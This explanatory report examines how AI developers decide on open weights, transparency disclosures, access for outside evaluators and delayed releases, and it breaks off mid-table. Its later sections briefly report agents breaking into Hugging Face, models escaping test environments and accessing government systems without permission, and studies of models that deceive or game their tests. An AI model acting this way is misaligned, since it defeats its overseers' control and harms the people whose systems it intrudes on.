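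In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It said it wanted to make AI widely available and that people around the world should be able to build on open models made in the United States. The timing suggests competition mattered too. In January 2025 DeepSeek had released R1, an open model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Within two weeks Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Foster classes gpt-oss as a lightweight version of OpenAI's main models. Two days after releasing it, OpenAI launched GPT-5 without open weights.

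OpenAI's ownership explains little of this history. OpenAI kept its Dota work to itself as a nonprofit, released GPT-2 after taking investors' money, and had the same capped-profit structure when it withheld GPT-4 and when it released the weights of gpt-oss.

### Meta: the same owner, the opposite policy

Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody soon leaked the weights. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially. Mark Zuckerberg has controlled Meta throughout its work on large language models, so a change of control can't explain the change of policy.

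Zuckerberg publicly gave commercial reasons for releasing Meta's models. In a passage quoted by Foster, he said that open-source software "often becomes an industry standard", which makes it easier for Meta to build other people's improvements into its own products. In July 2024 he added that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so releasing them openly cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. He didn't want Meta to depend on another company's AI the way it depended on Apple's phones. He also argued that openness would be safer and would spread the benefits of AI more widely.

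Llama's licence fits the commercial reasons best. It required any company with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for permission, and it barred everyone from using Llama's output to train a competing language model. These conditions stop Meta's largest rivals from benefiting but do little to prevent crimes or accidents.

A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. The same day, he told investors that some models were too large for most people to run, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. Meta has since withheld the weights of some models.

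By then, Llama 4, released in April 2025, had disappointed many programmers. Meta was planning to spend more than $60 billion that year, mostly on infrastructure for AI, and had begun hiring researchers on enormous pay packages for a new laboratory. DeepSeek and Alibaba were also giving away models at least as good as Llama, which weakened Meta's original reasons for openness. Meta no longer had to fund a free alternative to OpenAI's models itself, and its own models were less likely to become the standard.

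The higher cost of Meta's models and the smaller commercial benefit of giving them away seem to explain the timing better than safety does, since Llama's capabilities had not suddenly jumped. Safety may also have been a real consideration.

### DeepMind: from AlphaFold 2 to tighter rules

DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014 and still aims to use AI for science. Its best-known scientific work is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In July 2021 DeepMind published a full description of AlphaFold 2 and its code. Over the following year it put predictions for more than 200 million proteins into a free database.

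DeepMind said it published AlphaFold to help biologists everywhere. It also had scientific reasons to publish. A university group released a competing program at the same time, and credit in science goes to people whose results others can check and use. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

In November 2021 Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs to develop drugs with AI. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion. When DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, they withheld the code. Scientists could use the model through a website, which limited the number of predictions and did not allow commercial use.

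DeepMind said it had consulted experts on biological security, but one of its research leaders also said the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to find drugs commercially. The restrictions fit the commercial reason better, because a ban on commercial use stops a drug company but would hardly deter someone who wanted to make a weapon. AlphaFold 3 was also much better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting how proteins bind to potential drugs, which is the ability Isomorphic sells.

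Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest, and in November 2024 DeepMind released the code and gave academics the weights on request, for non-commercial use only. By then, university and company researchers were releasing their own versions, so secrecy gave DeepMind less of an advantage.

DeepMind has also tightened its rules on publishing papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. Google had already seen a competitor benefit from its openness when OpenAI built the GPT series using the transformer, a design for language models that Google researchers published in 2017.

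Hassabis's email to Musk is some evidence against a purely commercial explanation. In January 2016 he argued that open-sourcing AI was dangerous, years before DeepMind had a chatbot or a drug company to protect. But he was writing to the backer of a new competitor that was using openness to recruit researchers. His later caution is at least consistent with this argument, but DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in full when it had no product that publication would harm.

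Google has become slower to share its research, but it has shared more model weights over the same period. Since February 2024 it has released the weights of Gemma, a family of small models related to its main Gemini models.

### Who gives weights away now

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that engineers take pride in having others build on their work. He called open source more a matter of culture than of commerce, though he added that it attracts talented people. The company's licences became less restrictive as its reputation grew. Under the licence for DeepSeek-V2, anyone who trained a model on its output had to accept DeepSeek's conditions for the new model, but the company dropped that rule for R1.

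Alibaba and Amazon rent out computing power, so they can profit from a free model if people run it on their servers. Alibaba gives away models of its own. Amazon, as Foster notes, offers open models from other companies, including DeepSeek and Meta, but it kept the weights of its own Nova models closed even though they were not the best available.

Mistral, a French company that sells AI services to businesses, became known for an open model in 2023 but kept its first Large model closed in 2024. It later went back to releasing the weights of its biggest models, including the 675-billion-parameter Large 3 in December 2025. Customers who don't want to send private data to an American or Chinese company can run such a model themselves and pay Mistral for help.

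The nonprofit Ai2 and the Swiss Apertus project release their training data and code as well as their weights. An earlier project, BLOOM, brought together hundreds of volunteer researchers in 2022 to build a multilingual model in public. These developers want other people to be able to study and rebuild their models, which requires more than the weights.

### Does market position explain more than ownership?

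Foster's list of major open language models up to August 2025 allows a rough test. He recorded whether each developer opened its leading model or only a smaller or older one:

| Developer and model | Owner at the time | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, BLOOM | Private company | Leading model |
| Meta, Llama | Listed company, controlled by its founder | Leading model |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Falcon | State body | Leading model |
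| Mistral, Mistral 7B | Private company | Leading model |
| Alibaba, Qwen1.5 | Listed company | Leading model |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V2 | Private company, controlled by its founder | Leading model |
| Google, Gemma | Listed company, controlled by its founders | Lightweight version |
| xAI, Grok-1 | Private company, controlled by its founder | Older model |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Company controlled by a nonprofit | Lightweight version |

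Ownership doesn't separate the developers that opened their best models from those that didn't. Meta and Google are both publicly traded companies whose founders hold most of the votes, but only Meta opened its best model. The only nonprofit-controlled developer on the list opened a lightweight model.

Market position better explains which models developers open. Google and OpenAI had some of the strongest models when they released their lightweight versions, and the six developers that opened their leading models were all behind those two companies. The exception is xAI, which was also behind but opened a model it was about to replace.

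*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their share while the challengers DeepSeek and Alibaba had gained. Downloads measure user demand, so they do not explain why developers share models.

The list includes only developers that opened something, so it leaves out those that were behind and stayed closed. Amazon was behind when it kept Nova closed. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in early 2023 and kept the weights of its first Claude models closed. Concern about misuse may explain Anthropic's decision, but the company was also selling access to Claude and had no cloud business or social network to support with a free model. Meta became less open as it fell further behind, which is the opposite of what one would expect from market position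 alone.

What a developer sells helps to explain these cases. A company that mainly sells access to its models gives up its main income if it releases its best model openly, unless free rivals have already left it little such income to lose. A company that sells computing power or advertising gives up much less, but it still needs some benefit from openness to justify the cost of training.

Concern for safety could produce much the same pattern as market position, because the strongest models are usually the most dangerous to release, so evidence about motives is more useful here than the pattern itself. Sutskever said that competition was the main reason for secrecy about GPT-4, and DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3 in a way that protected its sister company's business. Among these cases, the staged release of GPT-2 is the best evidence of secrecy motivated by caution.

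Ownership seems to matter more for training data. Foster observes that few companies release their full data, and that the models released with it tend to be smaller ones from universities, governments and groups with social goals. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Google and OpenAI also withheld the data for Gemma and gpt-oss, which were far from their best models. Companies have other reasons to keep data private, since it may reveal how they built their stronger models, and authors and publishers have sued several of them for training on copyrighted work.

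Nvidia publishes open models and many of the datasets used to train them. It also sells the chips that other developers need to train on that data.

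## What developers disclose about their models, and to whom

Nvidia publishes many of its datasets, but it declined to take part in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the index, which is the best repeated measurement of what AI companies tell the public. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. The index's scores show how often openness and transparency occur together, and allow a rough comparison of different kinds of owner.

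### How the researchers score companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators about each company's flagship model. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The last 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

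The researchers invited 23 companies to write reports on themselves, and seven agreed. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents, and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two people then independently scored every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

Every company saw its scores before publication and could reply, whether or not it had written its own report. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by 9.7 points. The Israeli company AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work its staff put into answering the researchers.

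| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Information that was already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports by seven companies; the researchers' own reports on six |

These averages are a poor guide to the trend. Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, because companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers also changed the indicators, keeping only nine, adapting 36 and adding 55 new ones. They made some stricter. A company used to earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically tried to improve in the later stages of training.

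Some companies did disclose less, however. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the invited companies agreed to write reports, down from 74% the year before. But IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, raised their scores considerably even though the indicators were tougher.

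### Which companies disclose more

Companies are more willing to publish what their models can do than what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Wan and colleagues point out that good results on ability tests help to sell a model, whereas publishing a risk could help somebody sue the company. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its tests overlapped with its training data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

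The five companies that opened their flagship model's weights averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the other eight. But among those five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Anyone with the weights can see a model's size and structure, but not its training data or how the developer tested it.

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. A bank or hospital may want a lot of documentation before it buys a model, but most people who use a chatbot at home never ask for it.

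The true gap may be smaller, because a company can earn a point by saying that it lacks certain information and naming whoever has it. IBM and Writer told the researchers that they lacked important information about how their customers' users behave. The sample also leaves out companies that declined to take part, one of which had said that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that focus on business customers.

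IBM and Writer may also have less to lose by disclosing. They were the only companies to say what their models cost to build, about $10 million for IBM's and $7 million to $8 million for Writer's. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about computing power for the models that outsiders think used the most. This is consistent with how developers handle their weights, since a company that has spent billions to get ahead gives up more by explaining how it did so.

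### Do the scores differ by owner?

The averages below regroup Wan and colleagues' scores by owner and do not appear in their results. The groups reflect ownership in mid-2025, when Anthropic and xAI were still private.

| Owner | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company | IBM 95, Google 41, Amazon 39, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 46.4 |
| Private company with a mission guardian | Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35 | 40.5 |
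| Other private company | Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Mistral 18, xAI 14, Midjourney 14 | 36 |

Listed companies have the highest average score, but only because of IBM. Without it, their average falls to about 34, below both of the other groups. The private companies' average depends just as heavily on Writer and AI21 Labs, and the other four private companies average under 20. Scores within the listed group differ by up to 69 points, while the group averages differ by only about 10.

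A standard way to compare such groupings is to calculate the share of the variation in the 13 scores that each accounts for. The share would be 100% if all companies within each group had the same score, and 0% if all groups had the same average. Sorting the companies at random would account for about 8% on average with two groups, and about 17% with three.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Share of variation |
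|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses, or not | 2 | 62% |
| Wrote its own report, or not | 2 | 39% |
| Opened the model's weights, or not | 2 | 10% |
| Kind of owner | 3 | 4% |

Grouping the companies by kind of owner therefore explains differences in disclosure less well than grouping them at random usually would. Ownership could still have a modest effect, because 13 companies are too few to rule one out. The groupings also overlap. For example, four of the five listed companies wrote their own reports, but only two of the six in the last group did, which could easily account for any small advantage the listed companies have.

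Changes in scores over time are also evidence against ownership as the main explanation. Meta's score halved even though Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout. OpenAI's score fell 14 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but it wrote its 2025 report months before it restructured that October.

The total score doesn't show how much developers differed in disclosing their models' risks and what they had done to reduce them, a difference that may have to do with their missions. On the ten indicators that cover this, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 7, and only IBM, with 9, did better. Google scored 3, Meta 1, and Alibaba and xAI 0. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what went into their models.

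One would expect this pattern from a developer that thinks information about safety should spread but information about capabilities should not, as Bostrom recommended, and also from two close rivals that want to protect their methods while reassuring customers and regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic are hardly independent cases, since former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and in 2025 Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did. Google DeepMind also states a humanitarian aim, so such an aim alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the pattern. A developer can also publish information about risks without handling them well. The AI Safety Index, a separate set of grades, is an attempt to judge how well developers handle them.

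Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, so industry-wide conditions neither prevent disclosure nor force it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored companies that belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, all came near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

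The first part of this argument is convincing, but companies can differ in what they disclose for reasons other than their priorities. Copyright lawsuits, for instance, make it riskier to disclose training data, and some companies face far more of them than others. Citing a company's priorities also explains little if the only evidence for them is its score. Better evidence would be the company publishing something it had good commercial reasons to hide.

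The index leaves out nonprofits and universities, so it can't show whether developers without shareholders are more transparent. Wan and colleagues excluded them, reasoning that their practices naturally differ from those of for-profit companies. Ai2 and the Swiss Apertus project would presumably score well on training data, since they release theirs. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies that gave outsiders access to its data.

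### What outside evaluators see at Anthropic

A developer can also show selected outsiders what it won't publish. Until recently, these outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Apollo thinks no test of a finished model could have caught the problem.

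Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that September to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access, starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

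Anthropic's reason for letting independent evaluators study unpublished material is that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The evaluators can tell the public what they conclude. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company can't veto what METR publishes but can make it remove sensitive details.

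METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

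Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. A company would want to withhold such information whether it feared a dangerous race or wanted to stay ahead of its rivals, so the redactions don't reveal Anthropic's motives. Similarly, OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 would not have revealed its motives if Sutskever had not explained it.

How much a company redacts probably depends on the subject of the evaluation. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape their developers' control. METR, the evaluator, said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. A study of research speed deals more directly with trade secrets than a study of control does. The pilot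 also shows that a developer can give evaluators access without having a mission guardian, since Google and Meta have none.

Despite heavy redactions, the public learned details from METR that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report. In that version, published in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with METR's disclosures about the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

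The public version was not false, since both versions gave a figure below two, but it gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's staff had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It disagreed with the company in finding it plausible that those models had reached an early warning threshold.

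### OpenAI's assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will look for models that try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. Apollo says its right to explain the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

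| Evaluator | Developer | Period | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Ongoing | Risks and safety practices, with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months | Models in training, testing and internal use, within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which several companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought the programme plausibly met that commitment but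 clearly fell short of Altman's promise.

Altman's promise was specific enough for outsiders to check, and people noticed within days that OpenAI had not fully kept it. But the programme is a pilot, so the company may still widen access.

### Can evaluators hold a developer to account?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR also discloses connections to AI companies that might require an accountant to refuse a client: some of its employees have strong social ties to people at those companies, and it works in a research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff.

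METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which counts against the idea that friendship has silenced it. In May 2026, it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion, and expected it to revise the public version (METR, 2026). Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and could presumably stop inviting it, whereas a bank can't send its regulator's supervisors away.

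Evaluators can't halt a model's release either, but they can inform the people who have that power. They could also help Anthropic's trustees judge a model's risks, which the trustees would probably need outside help to do.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a company's tests may have learned only to pass them. Cotra therefore thinks the evidence itself should be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

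Anthropic's redactions show how far current practice is from Cotra's proposal. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might well have read it differently. But publishing the evidence could have helped rivals build dangerous systems sooner, and adopting Cotra's proposal would mean accepting some of that risk. Letting several evaluators with different views see the same material would partly solve the problem, though Anthropic has so far given most of its other evaluators less access than it gave METR.

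### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them, because outsiders may not know which documents exist. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

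OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

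The two accounts are at least partly compatible, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it a document that company policy protects. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules were at the time, and whether OpenAI had punished other staff for similar breaches. Only the last would show whether the company was enforcing a general rule or singling out people who had embarrassed it.

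Even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious, because they may not know exactly what is allowed. When OpenAI announced its assessors five weeks later, its protocols included a section on discussions with employees. Such rules could protect staff who speak frankly, or restrict what they may say.

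## Whether mission-led developers release differently

Evaluators and employees can warn that a model is dangerous, but the developer decides when to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a declared public purpose and a mission guardian. If these features affect release decisions, the two companies would delay, restrict or cancel releases more often than ordinary companies do. Both held models back in 2026, citing safety, but ordinary companies sometimes have good reasons to do the same.

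### What would count as evidence

Delaying a release is evidence that a mission guided the developer if a company that wanted only profit would not have waited in the same position. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model now instead of in two months. If an early release would probably cost it $3 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, a profit-seeker would wait. If the expected losses are only $1 billion, a profit-seeker would release the model now. A developer that waits in that case gives up $1 billion, so it must value the extra safety, or something else that nobody pays it for, at at least $1 billion.

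Outsiders rarely know these sums, but other facts can help them judge a developer's motives. If a government ordered a restriction, the restriction is not evidence of the developer's motives. A developer without enough computers to serve everyone loses little by turning customers away. The staged release of GPT-2 also cost OpenAI little, because the company was not yet selling access to its models. Outsiders can also compare a developer's decision with what ordinary companies did with similar models.

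### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software. The company called this programme Project Glasswing and said it was restricting access because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

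In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It found that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The danger was therefore real, though Anthropic may have overstated part of it.

The restriction kept Anthropic from putting its best model on general sale for about two months. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

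A profit-seeking company might well have accepted the same cost. If customers had used Mythos Preview to attack a bank or a hospital, the victims could have sued Anthropic, and governments might have imposed strict rules on it. Google, which makes a major operating system and a major browser, is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers. The largest models need a lot of computing power, so Anthropic might not have been able to serve everyone anyway. Saying publicly that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it. The best argument for the mission explanation is that Anthropic acted before anyone had reported serious harm from the model.

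The US government, not Anthropic, imposed the restrictions that followed in June. Within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government also restricted a related model, Mythos 5, and later asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" during a government assessment of the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, and the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5.

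So a government department was more cautious about Fable 5 than Anthropic, the mission-led company that built it. This is only weak evidence against the view that missions make developers careful, because the two were partly judging different risks. Anthropic had to judge whether its safeguards would stop ordinary users from misusing the model. The department used an export-control directive, which suggests that it was also worried about who could use the model abroad.

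### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI and described steps Anthropic was already taking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated a six-week delay in training and a pause in releases as the same decision, but the six weeks apply only to training.

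| Measure | What Anthropic gives up | Commercial reason to do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models until the filters that detect misuse improve | Sales of new models | Misuse could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks, to January | Time in the race | Better security protects the model from theft |
| Limits on staff use of one new model during further testing | Faster work by its own staff | A model that misbehaves could damage the company's systems |
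| A 14-day wait before each new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Faster research | Staff get time to find faults first |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph from Amodei's essay in which he gives two main reasons for delaying it. He wants to make the model's weights more secure and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

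Investors did not seem to expect a large loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That doesn't prove the delay did Anthropic no harm, because the shares had been volatile since they began trading 11 days earlier, and over the weekend people in the industry had spread rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But if shareholders had thought that a six-week delay would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, the price should have fallen.

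A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was part of Anthropic's normal cycle. If the company had just finished pretraining some models, it could spend the six weeks on the later stages of training, which use the same computers, and lose very little. Records of how Anthropic used its computers would show whether this was the case. The METR staff working inside the company might be able to check those records, though Anthropic could redact their findings.

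Anthropic's staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. According to Nolan, Amodei said the company had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. While these people work on safeguards, they aren't making the next model more capable. Some of the work will still help Anthropic commercially, since customers want a model that does what they ask.

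Anthropic's pretraining delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In that model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

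This estimate covers the benefit of the delay, which can differ in size from Anthropic's losses. Anthropic could lose a large contract to a rival because its next model came out six weeks late, even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days. Still, if Anthropic's research continues at nearly full speed, it would give up little of its technical lead.

The 14-day wait could slow Anthropic more. Lifland predicts that maintaining it through a period of very rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly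 worse.

A company with a lead of a few months could see it shrink considerably if it alone lost a month. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay as experimental, so Anthropic could drop it if it began to harm the company. The delay is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

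### OpenAI's pauses and the missing comparison

OpenAI also slowed down in 2026, but after things had gone wrong. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in in July had forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment.

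In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission, and paused training of its most advanced models again. A week later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but the Otago Daily Times headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, suggests that OpenAI cancelled the release.

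Most companies would stop selling a product that might break into a government website. OpenAI also announced its decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when showing restraint was especially useful. The developers may have been sincere in making these pauses, but a company seeking only profit would probably have made them too.

Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, which makes the delay somewhat better evidence of a mission. But Anthropic had already seen many warnings. Johnson writes that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had also escaped from test environments that summer, sometimes hacking into real systems.

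The most important comparison is with companies that have no mission guardian, such as Google and Meta, but it is difficult because a company doesn't have to announce that it has postponed a model. A developer that has publicly promised to be careful has more reason to announce a delay, so counting announced delays would make mission-led developers look more cautious than they are. Ordinary companies can also publicly set conditions, as DeepSeek did in December for the weights of its strongest models.

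### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence made a more drastic promise to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which would be its only goal and only product. Ilya Sutskever founded the company with two colleagues in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They wanted to protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Without customers, the company has no product launches to rush and no sales to lose if it stops to fix a problem.

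The company kept its promise through 2025, and giving up sales did not stop it from raising money. Investors put in $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, though it might have raised more with a successful product.

A developer seeking profit could have chosen the same plan. A newcomer in 2024 would have struggled to win customers from ChatGPT, and serving them would have taken computers away from research. Investors who expect superintelligence to be enormously valuable may not mind waiting for it. They will still want a return eventually, so the plan only postpones the pressure to earn money.

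Sutskever began to qualify the promise in November 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might change its plan if superintelligence took longer than expected, and that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI in use. The second reason is a serious argument for gradual release, because people may not find faults, and governments may not take the risks seriously, until they have seen a system at work. But a company with impatient investors could give the same reasons.

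The promise also gave little indication of how the company would behave with a finished model. By the end of 2025 the company had neither released a model nor had to choose between selling a dangerous one and withholding it.

### Promises to pause, before and after

Between 2023 and 2025, four of the largest developers wrote safety frameworks, policies on how they will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to any they find. Each included some kind of promise to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four companies have since weakened or abandoned those promises.

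| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
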